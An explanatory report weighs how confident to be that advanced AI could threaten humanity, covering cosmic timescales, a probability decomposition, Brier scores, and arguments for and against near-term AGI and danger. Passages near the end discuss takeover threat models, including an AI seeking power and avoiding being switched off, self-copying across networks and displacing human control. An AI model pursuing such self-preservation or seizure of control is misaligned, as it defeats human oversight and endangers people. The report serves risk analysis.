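# How confident to be about whether, and how soon, advanced AI could threaten humanity

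## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

Researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could ever endanger humanity, and those who think it could disagree about how soon. The most sweeping denial is that AI will be no threat before the heat death of the universe, the predicted end state in which no usable energy is left. Cosmologists often place heat death around 10¹⁰⁰ years from now or later. Human beings will almost certainly have died out or changed beyond recognition long before then, so the denial amounts to claiming that AI will never be a threat, in this century or any later one.

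Other people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, within a few years. They expect an existential catastrophe to follow: human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Many hold views in between, and spread their probability over dates from a few years to many decades away. Comparing these views requires a sense of the timescales, a way to split the question into parts, and a few terms from probability.

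### How long "ever" is

*A Dying Universe*, by the astrophysicists Adams and Laughlin, gives a timetable for the far future. It counts time in "cosmological decades", with decade *n* meaning 10ⁿ years after the Big Bang. The universe is roughly 10¹⁰ years old, so the present is decade 10. By about decade 14, galaxies run out of gas, normal star formation ends, and the smallest and longest-lived stars burn out. Dead stars then hold most of the ordinary matter until about decade 37, if protons decay as some theories predict. Black holes outlast them and evaporate slowly until about decade 100. While black holes are still evaporating, energy flows and work remains possible, so heat death can come only after they are gone.

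Heat death may not come even then. The nineteenth-century idea was a universe at one uniform temperature, in which no engine can run. Adams and Laughlin point out that a universe that keeps expanding never settles at one temperature, so it cannot reach heat death in that sense. It could still reach a state in which nothing generates further entropy and no work gets done, but they left open whether ours will. They wrote in 1996, two years before astronomers announced that the expansion is speeding up, and they expected later physics to revise parts of their timetable dramatically.

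Some proposed revisions are very large. In *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants from gravitational pair production*, Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom (2024) calculated that the curvature of spacetime alone makes dense objects lose energy, as black holes are thought to do. A neutron star would then last at most about 10⁶⁸ years. White dwarfs would last longer, but far less than the 10¹¹⁰⁰ years that an earlier estimate gave for them if protons never decay.

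Recent observations raise a more basic doubt about whether the universe will end in heat death, because they suggest that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, changes over time. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) lists three possible outcomes. Dark energy may recover its strength and tear everything apart, it may fade to almost nothing, or its density may turn negative, in which case the universe collapses. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, fitted a model of the collapsing kind to the data. In their best fit, the universe stops expanding about 11 billion years from now and ends in a "big crunch" about 20 billion years from now. They add that the observations still need checking, and the data constrain their model only loosely.

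This hardly matters for the claim about AI. Twenty billion years is about four million times the length of recorded history, and Earth will stop supporting people much sooner than that. The Sun brightens as it ages, and the weathering of rock removes carbon dioxide from the air. On most older estimates, land plants will have too little carbon dioxide to survive about a billion years from now. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, found that if weathering depends only weakly on temperature, the loss of carbon dioxide slows and for a while reverses. Plants then last 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until heat kills them. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026) gives a similar upper limit, using a three-dimensional climate model. Animals may have less time, because *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*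 (2021) estimates that oxygen will fall below 1% of its present level after a mean of 1.08 billion years, plus or minus 0.14 billion.

| Span | Years | How settled the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded history | about 5,000 | well established |
| Age of our species | about 300,000 | depends on how one classifies early fossils |
| Earth's habitable future | 1 to 2 billion | climate models; plants may outlast animals |
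| Time to the end of normal star formation | up to about 10¹⁴ | Adams and Laughlin give 10¹² to 10¹⁴ for galaxies to run out of gas |
| Time to heat death | more than about 10¹⁰⁰ | a prediction; fails if the universe collapses |

The era of stars takes up about one part in 10⁸⁶ of the time until heat death, so for nearly all of the period the denial covers, there may be nobody left to threaten.

### Four questions in one

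A person who says that AI will never be a threat may have any of four things in mind:

1. Is AGI possible, in the sense that people could build it at all?
2. If it is possible, when does it arrive?
3. If it arrives, does it threaten humanity?
4. Does humanity last long enough to build it?

A firm "no" on any one of possibility, danger or survival is enough to support the denial. An answer about timing is not enough, unless the answer is "never". Believing that AGI is five hundred years away is a reason to worry about other things first, but it is not a reason to think that AGI will be harmless when it comes.

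The question of survival gets the least attention of the four. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, a preprint by a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, cites an estimate by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott that our species will last between 0.2 and 8 million years in total, with 95% confidence. Gott's method assumes that we live at no special moment in that span, which is open to dispute. If the estimate is roughly right, people will be able to build AGI for only a small fraction of the time that Earth remains habitable. A nuclear war or an engineered plague could also end that period early, and the denial would then come true only because a catastrophe had left people unable to build AGI.

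Forecasts are also hard to compare because people define AGI differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models largely drafted the review, and researchers checked it. Other definitions it collects require the versatility of a well-educated adult, or performance that matches the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. The forecast date depends heavily on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the review, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave even odds that full automation of labour would be achievable only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when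 a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably changes society, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

"Threat" also needs a definition. In a loose sense, AI threatens humanity if it would cause a catastrophe unless people intervened, even if they do intervene. In a strict sense, only an actual existential catastrophe counts. The rest of this report uses the strict sense, which is easier to forecast because we can say what would settle the question. The strict sense also makes it easier to deny that AI threatens humanity, because someone can think AI is very dangerous and still expect people to contain it.

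### Putting the parts together

Let t stand for the number of years from now. Let f(t) be the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and let r(t) be the chance that AGI threatens humanity, given that it arrives at t. The chance that a threatening AGI arrives by some date T is then

P(threat by T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) r(t) dt

For each possible arrival date up to T, the formula multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance that such an arrival proves dangerous, and adds up the results. The danger r can vary with the arrival date t, because safety methods and governments would differ between an AGI built next year and one built in three centuries.

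Unlike an ordinary probability density, f(t) can add up to less than 1 over all dates, because AGI may never arrive. If the obstacles are independent, one can write f(t) = q · g(t) · S(t), where q is the chance that AGI is possible, g(t) is the density of arrival dates if it is possible and nothing ends humanity first, and S(t) is the chance that humanity survives to t. The four questions correspond to q (possibility), g (timing), r (danger) and S (survival). Independence is a simplification, since a war that made human survival less likely might also speed up work on AI.

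Some invented figures show how the sum behaves.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance of a threat if it does | Product | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now to 2100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2100 to 3000 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| After 3000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.061 |

The arrival column adds up to 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance that AGI never comes. Neither f nor r can be negative, so the running total never falls as T gets later. Denying that AI will threaten humanity before the heat death is therefore the strongest possible denial, because it also rules out a threat before 2050, 2100 and every other earlier date. The claim that AI will threaten humanity at some time before the heat death is weak, since a person can accept it while expecting no threat for a thousand years.

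The formula also shows what someone must believe to deny the risk. Suppose they put the total at one in a million. If they allow a 10% chance of danger given arrival, they must put the chance of AGI ever arriving at one in 100,000. If they keep the 75% chance of arrival from the table, the average danger given arrival can be no more than about 1.3 in a million. A total that small requires either one tiny factor or several fairly small ones that multiply to the same result.

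The total probability that an event will have happened can only rise over time, but it can level off below 100%, as it does at 6.1% in the table. Mandel writes that even infinitesimal probabilities accumulate over vast times, so the chance of technological disaster to our species may approach 100%. Whether it does depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened already, and on how fast that rate declines.

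The formula dates the threat from the arrival of AGI, although a catastrophe could follow years later. To date the catastrophe itself, one would replace r(t) with the chance that the catastrophe has happened by T. The formula also ignores AI that falls short of AGI, which Sarma and colleagues note could still pose significant risks in areas like cybersecurity and biological research. The original sentence denies a threat from AI of any kind, so defending it requires ruling out more than the integral covers.

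### Credence, calibration and sharpness

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. You can estimate yours by comparing the claim with a lottery. If you would be equally happy to win a prize if the claim is true or to win the same prize if you draw a red ball from an urn in which 20 of the 100 balls are red, your credence is 0.2. Credences also have to be consistent with one another, so your credence that AI will threaten humanity by 2100 can't be higher than your credence that it ever will.

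Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone takes little skill, since a forecaster in a town where it rains on 70% of days can achieve it by saying "70%" every morning. A calibrated forecaster who can also tell the wet days from the dry ones gives probabilities closer to 0 and 1, a quality called sharpness.

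The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both. For each forecast, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three people forecast rain on the same 20 days. The sky is dark on ten of the mornings, and rain falls on nine of those days. The sky is unclear on the other ten, and rain falls on five of them.

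| Forecaster | Dark sky | Unclear sky | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% | 50% | 0.17 |
| Cleo | 99% | 80% | 0.22 |

Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ben scores better because his probabilities are sharper. Cleo gives more extreme probabilities than either of them and scores worst, because her extra confidence is unjustified.

Scores like these need many settled forecasts, and there are none on this question. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI experts have no track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can measure how well calibrated they are about it. A forecast that something will never happen is even harder to score, because it could always fail later and so can never be confirmed.

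The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. Suppose one person gives an event a chance of one in a thousand and another gives it one in a million. Both score almost exactly 0 if the event does not happen, and they score 0.998 and 0.999998 if it does. A thousandfold difference in probability therefore changes the score by at most 0.002. Under a logarithmic score, which is −ln p if the event happens, they would score 6.9 and 13.8, but their scores would still be almost identical if it did not happen.

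### How firmly a person holds a probability

Suppose you have flipped one coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads. A second coin comes from a box of trick coins, and you know nothing about its bias. Your credence that the next flip lands heads is 50% for each coin. Now suppose you flip each coin ten times and all twenty flips come up heads.

If you began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, your credence in heads on the next flip after h heads in n flips should be (h + 1)/(n + 2). That gives 511/1,012, or 50.5%, for the tested coin and 11/12, or about 92%, for the unknown coin. The two credences started equal, but the same evidence moved the first by half a percentage point and the second by 42. Philosophers call a credence's resistance to new evidence its resilience, or, in plainer terms, its firmness.

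A probability's firmness is separate from how close it is to 0 or 1. The 50% for the tested coin is as far as possible from both, yet new evidence would barely change it. Someone who has thought about AI for an afternoon may say "one in a thousand" and then revise it to one in ten after a single good argument. The word "confident" can refer to either property, so "I am confident that AI is no threat" can mean that the speaker's credence in a threat is tiny, or that little could change it.

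## The case for near-certainty that AI will not threaten humanity

Someone who is nearly certain that AI will not threaten humanity may mean never, not for centuries, or not this decade, and these claims need very different support. "Never" requires an obstacle that no later invention can overcome. "Not for centuries" requires only an obstacle that people are likely to take centuries to remove. "Not this decade" requires only a list of what current AI lacks and a judgement about how fast researchers can supply it. The failures of today's chatbots are good evidence about the next few years but almost no evidence about machines in the year 3000.

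Most people who defend near-certainty that AI will not threaten humanity argue that AGI is impossible or far off. A smaller group accepts that AGI may come but argues that it would do no great harm.

### A theorem about learning from human data

The most formal argument comes from cognitive science. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues set out to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like cognition by training a machine on examples of human behaviour. They are mainly concerned with the study of the mind, and think that scientists who treat chatbots as models of human thought end up with a distorted picture of it. They call any AI system people could build in the short run a "decoy" at best.

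Their proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. If the task is infeasible for her, they reason, it is infeasible for real companies too. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, where each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person showed in it. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

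Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set that would count as human-like in situation s, and n measures the size of the situations. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of a machine that picks behaviours at random. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Ingenia's method may also fail most of the time, provided its chance of success meets the same kind of bound. The theorem is that her task is intractable even though she only has to beat random guessing by a little, some of the time.

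The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would yield a fast solution to another already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is samples of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The task is to tell whether some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, given a promise that one of the two is true.

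Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh samples. That program would beat chance by a measurable margin if a perfect program existed, and could not otherwise. Her method would therefore solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution, so she cannot have such a method.

"Intractable" means that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of n. To see why that could support "never", suppose the best method takes 2ⁿ steps on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second.

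| Size n | Steps needed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about a thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40,000 years |
| 200 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | about 5 × 10³⁴ years |
| 420 | 2.7 × 10¹²⁶ | about 9 × 10¹⁰⁰ years |

The last computation would take longer than the usual estimate of the time until the heat death of the universe. Faster hardware barely helps, because a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more bits in the same time.

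Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that Perfect-vs-Chance is hard but argues that the proof uses the letter D for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly in the reduction. A method might learn well from human behaviour and fail on the artificial samples of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the reduction would not hold. The proof would then show only that no method learns quickly from every possible distribution, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

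To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "labels of the pictures in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those pictures, which machines have been doing since 2012. The same argument would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

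Real data have structure. Chess players make legal moves, and natural images have regularities at every scale. A learning method with suitable built-in preferences, which researchers call inductive biases, can exploit such structure even though it would fail on arbitrary data. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that a computer must be able to sample the distribution D quickly, but Guerzhoy answers that this requirement still allows a great many distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, reports that van Rooij qualified the result when presenting it, saying that learning is hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Inductive biases are assumptions of this kind.

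One could try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, a person can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no machine could learn to predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy does not find such cases interesting, and another person without the key could not predict the result either. He adds that he has not proved that human behaviour can be learned, so it may still turn out to be too hard to learn.

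Even a repaired theorem would only partly settle whether human-like AI is possible, because it concerns learning from human examples. It would not rule out machines that learn by trial and error, brain simulations, or methods nobody has thought of. It also would not show that AI is safe, because a decoy connected to weapons or power grids could do great harm without thinking as people do. The success of language models does not refute the theorem, since its defenders can call every new model another decoy. But the threshold in the formula looks strange, because language models already beat random guessing by an enormous margin at producing replies that people find acceptable. This suggests that human behaviour is far more learnable than the worst case.

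### The claim that mathematics cannot capture a mind

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that no machine will ever achieve AGI, however fast computers become. Their paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restates the thesis of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and answers its critics. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body in a natural and social environment, and that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no algorithm can reproduce what people do when they hold a conversation or adapt to something new.

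The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if watching one example for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many examples at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a single player who wins and loses equally often is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their money after every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average because a few very lucky players win so much, but the typical player has about 52 cents.

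Landgrebe and Smith then apply the idea to machine learning. A model that does well on its training data will do well on new data only if the new data come from the same distribution. They argue that human life keeps producing situations from new distributions, so no amount of past data can guarantee future performance.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they accept that brains are physical objects, but they dispute the common reply that a powerful enough computer could therefore simulate one. They call it a conjecture that a computer can simulate any physical system. A simulation would also need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything around them, which nobody can measure. Even a perfect copy of one brain, they add, would give only one path through an unpredictable world.

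If the argument succeeded, it would put the chance of AGI at zero for every future date, at least for machines that run on computation. But the lack of a guarantee that a machine will succeed doesn't mean that it must fail.

People have no such guarantee either, and they often cope. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and define intelligence as the ability to respond well to new situations without preparation. People are physical systems with this ability, and evolution produced it without any equations for it. Landgrebe and Smith's case therefore depends on the further claim that engineers cannot produce the ability in a computer without first having a complete model of a mind.

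The gamble also shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to model. One can predict the long-run decline of a player's money quite accurately by working with its logarithm. Landgrebe and Smith reply that so simple an example does not carry over to real complex systems. That may be right, but it does not follow from the definition of ergodicity. AGI also does not obviously require a machine to reproduce everything a human brain does. Landgrebe and Smith accept that computers can run partial models of complex systems, and they give language models as their example. People have to build partial models to find out how far they can go.

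Landgrebe and Smith's case about recent AI results is narrower than their thesis might suggest. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software faults. The audit, published in February 2026, examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some official solutions from memory. Memorised answers inflate scores, but some of the flaws, such as tests that reject correct answers, lower them. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that includes private code, leading models scored about 23% at its release, against more than 70% for comparable models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the greater difficulty explains some of the gap.

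Landgrebe and Smith also acknowledge that flawed tests are no evidence that AGI is impossible. But they predict that tests on material absent from training will show that machines cannot cope with novelty. A score of 23% on such problems already counts against the strong form of that prediction, and they themselves report that models make measurable progress on tests that resist memorisation. If scores on new tests keep rising, the prediction fails, although someone could still defend the claim of "never" by pointing to abilities that no test has yet measured.

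### Limits of chips and money

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, starts his argument with hardware. In the central passage of his December 2025 essay "Why AGI Will Not Happen", reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he complains that people discuss AGI as a philosophical thought experiment and forget that "computation is physical".

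A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them, and moving the numbers takes time and energy. Adding more arithmetic units does little good if they sit idle waiting for data. Engineers call this limit the von Neumann bottleneck. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), a debate between Dettmers and a critic, lists it among Dettmers's main reasons for expecting progress to stall.

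Independent work supports part of this. *Predicting GPU Performance*, a model from the research group Epoch AI, assumes that transistors cannot shrink below about the size of a silicon atom. It forecasts that the performance of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, will level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* adds that transistor density at the best available price stopped improving more than a decade ago.

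But the speed of a chip is only one of the quantities that matter. Asterisk gives the total computation for training a model as

training time × number of cores × peak speed × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. If peak speed stops rising, developers can still train for longer, buy more chips or waste less of what they have. Dan Fu, who works on chip software at Together AI, a company that sells computing for AI, stresses waste. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his reply to Dettmers: current chips are badly underused, and designing software and hardware together could bring the next tenfold gain. According to Plushcap's *Research POV*, another summary of the same essay, he puts utilisation in state-of-the-art training at often only about 20%. Perfect utilisation would therefore give a factor of five, and the rest of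 the tenfold gain would have to come from elsewhere. Fu's employer also profits from optimism about computing.

Dettmers's own older figures show how much depends on the number of chips. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* discusses a 2015 essay in which he put the brain's processing at 10²¹ operations a second, and disputes how he arrived at that number. Even with that number, a million fully used GPUs at the top of Epoch AI's range would match the brain, or five million at 20% utilisation. If each chip draws a kilowatt, they would need one to five gigawatts, the output of one to several large power stations. The machine would be extremely wasteful compared with a brain, which runs on about 20 watts, and the calculation ignores the memory bottleneck, but it doesn't show that a law of nature rules out such a machine.

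The brain shows that matter can think on very little power, which is a problem for any physical argument that AI will never match human thinking. Dettmers (2025), who argues this in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, has replied in an online comment that silicon arranged as densely as a brain would overheat, and that nobody could manufacture it even with better cooling. That reply covers only silicon, and a reader has objected that Dettmers leaves out analogue devices such as memristors, which store and process information in the same place and might use far less energy. The argument holds only if these devices and all their successors disappoint for as long as people keep trying. Dettmers gives good grounds for expecting AI to become expensive to improve, and so for longer timelines, but not for the much stronger claim in his title.

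Dettmers's own recent work also casts some doubt on the premise that hardware sets the pace. Dettmers (2026), in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, describes taking a small language model from 0% to 24% on SWE-bench. He got the first 14 points by correcting misspelt function names and unclosed tags in the model's commands. None of this needed a faster chip, and it brought the small model close to the 25% that the much larger GPT-4o scored at the time. This is stronger evidence that cheap systems can catch up than that the best systems can keep improving cheaply.

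### A forecast with a date on it

In November 2025 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many users worry about AI, put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000, and added that on reflection it might be under one in 10,000. This estimate addresses only the question of timing, but unlike the other arguments, it makes a prediction that everyone will be able to check on 1 January 2033.

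The main argument is that general intelligence means learning quickly from little data, and that current AI learns very slowly. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, first studied a large set of human games and then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a human professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only about 23 years of practice, and so would have learned more than 2,500 times faster.

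The contributor thinks developers could not make up the difference with more data and computing. For many skills, such as psychotherapy or closed-door negotiation, hardly any recordings exist. The contributor also cites the philosopher Toby Ord on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Ord calculated that scaling it up by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

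These are serious obstacles to one route, but AlphaStar dates from 2019, so a comparison with it is weak evidence of how efficiently newer systems learn. The contributor also claimed that, up to late 2025, no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. A single verified discovery is enough to disprove this. Other forecasts of this kind also rely on evidence that becomes outdated. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the same forum, relies partly on the modest improvement from GPT-4 to o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025.

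If AGI needs several separate breakthroughs, the probability of reaching it soon can easily fall below one in 1,000. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. If each has a 30% chance of being solved by the end of 2032, and these chances are independent, the chance that researchers solve all six by then is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. The assumption of independence is weak, because one discovery might solve several of the problems together. Better generalisation, for example, might also bring data efficiency and reliability. The true figure could then be closer to 30% than to 0.07%. The list may also be wrong, since a system might match people at most tasks without learning from video.

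The contributor concedes that people will surely learn how to build AGI at some point if science continues for another thousand years. That is hard to reconcile with a low, constant yearly chance of AGI. A chance of one in 1,000 spread evenly over seven years is about one in 7,000 a year, and at that rate AGI would have only a 13% chance of arriving within a thousand years. Anyone who holds both views has to expect the yearly chance to rise steeply after 2032. The contributor also admits that the missing knowledge might come soon or might take more than a century, which is a reason to doubt short timelines but a strange basis for odds of 1,000 to 1.

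### AGI without the motive or the means

Even if these arguments about AGI are wrong, humanity might still be safe. The remaining arguments accept that AGI may arrive and address whether it would be dangerous.

The argument from motive is that people want power and fear death partly because evolution favoured ancestors who did, whereas AI systems have no such ancestry. A machine could therefore be brilliant at science and have no wish to rule. The main objection is that a system could seek power without craving it, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. People can also supply the motive by directing a capable system at their enemies.

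The argument from motive is especially hard to sustain as a case that AI will never threaten humanity, because it must hold for every powerful system anyone ever builds. If each system independently had only a one in 10,000 chance of ending up with dangerous aims, the chance that at least one of 10,000 systems would have them is about 63%. Whether that system could act on them would depend on its means and on whether people or other AI systems could stop it.

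Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, doubts that any system could have the means to threaten humanity. Slashdot, a technology news site, quotes him as denying that there can be an "omniscient, omnipotent solver of every problem". A machine that beats people at one thing need not beat them at others, and the world lacks the small set of fixed rules that a game like Go has. This is a reason to doubt scenarios in which an AI can do anything it likes. It does not show that a catastrophe requires omnipotence, since humans have driven many other species to extinction without it.

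Physical obstacles strengthen the argument. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers whether an AI could survive without people, starting from one server, a solar cell and one remote-controlled robot. The robot builds a second from scrap, the two build more, and after 20 doublings there are about a million. But if each robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs to control it, a million robots need ten billion GPUs, which makes the scenario implausible. Such an AI would depend on people to run its factories and power stations, so it would have a practical reason to keep them alive. But it might have no reason to leave them in charge, and a permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives. The obstacle also lasts only as long as robots need that much computing.

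*AGI is not a milestone* similarly argues that AI changes the economy only as firms and institutions adopt it, which takes decades, so the arrival of AGI would not be a sudden shock.

If *AGI is not a milestone* is right that adoption will be slow, governments and companies will have time to notice problems and respond. Slow adoption protects people best against dangers that grow with adoption, such as mass unemployment or reliance on faulty systems. It protects them less against an AI that copies itself across computer networks, or a small group that uses AI to design a weapon, because neither depends on widespread adoption.

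## The case for confidence that the danger is near

Someone who is confident that AI will soon endanger humanity may be sure of the date, the outcome, or both. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given firm dates for extremely capable AI, but he puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at only 10% to 25%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, are nearly certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone but don't claim to know when anyone will build it. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

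Confidence that the danger is near requires confidence both that powerful AI will arrive soon and that it will lead to disaster if it does. Someone who sees a 95% chance of powerful AI by 2030, and a 15% chance of disaster if it arrives, should put the chance of a disaster from AI built by 2030 at about 14%. Someone who puts those two chances at 30% and 95% should arrive at about 29%.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs people can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else will permanently curtail human potential. The chance of one or the other is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%.

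| | When powerful AI arrives | How it turns out |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | "almost certainly" by 2030 | 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe |
| MIRI | would be moderately surprised if it were still 20 years away | over 90% chance of extinction without a strong policy response |
| Alexander | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | about 44% chance of extinction or permanent loss |

The dates are for different levels of AI. Alexander means AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, MIRI means AI smarter than any human, and Amodei means even more powerful AI.

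### Amodei's dates

In a February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, described such a country as 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away but might also be "considerably further out". If "almost certainly" means 95%, the 2025 statement left only a 5% chance of arrival after 2030, which gives that caveat little weight.

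In *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, Hastings-Woodhouse explains the reasoning behind dates like these. Models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable. By 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. That is roughly the leap from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4. AI is also becoming good at coding and mathematics, the skills that AI research needs. Once it can do that research by itself, a company could run millions of automated researchers, and they could remove whatever obstacles remain.

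The case for confidence depends mostly on automated research. If AI can do AI research, it does not have to learn skills such as psychotherapy with today's methods, because it can first invent better ones. This is a reply to the argument that AI cannot learn such skills because hardly any recordings of them exist.

The same reasoning explains why so many forecasts cluster before 2030. Spending on AI cannot keep growing at its present rate, since a $1 trillion computing cluster is probably close to the most the American economy could sustain. The chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it has not arrived already, would then be high until about 2030 and fall afterwards. If 2030 passes without AGI, anyone who accepts this argument should push their forecast back by much more than two or three years.

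The weak point is the claim that 10,000 times more computing power will be enough. MIRI's own *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* accepts that some measures of performance improve predictably with computing power, but calls attempts to say how much computing power amounts to human-level intelligence "almost purely speculative".

### The trends at the end of 2026

The best-known evidence that the danger is near comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It gives models tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, and the tasks cover only some kinds of work, so the horizon doesn't show that the model can replace a person for four hours.

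By May 2026 the best models had exceeded the range of METR's test, and METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, for which METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

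A working year is about 50 working weeks, so going from week-long to year-long tasks takes between five and six doublings. Models would reach year-long tasks around the middle of 2028 if task length doubled every 3.6 months, or in early 2030 if it doubled every seven months, the rate METR first reported in 2025. Either date fits Amodei's forecast, if success on METR's tasks carries over to other work.

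According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by trial and error, which works best when a computer can check the answer. It works less well for choosing a new direction for research, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Automated AI research needs that kind of judgement, so the weakness gives some reason to doubt the argument for near dates.

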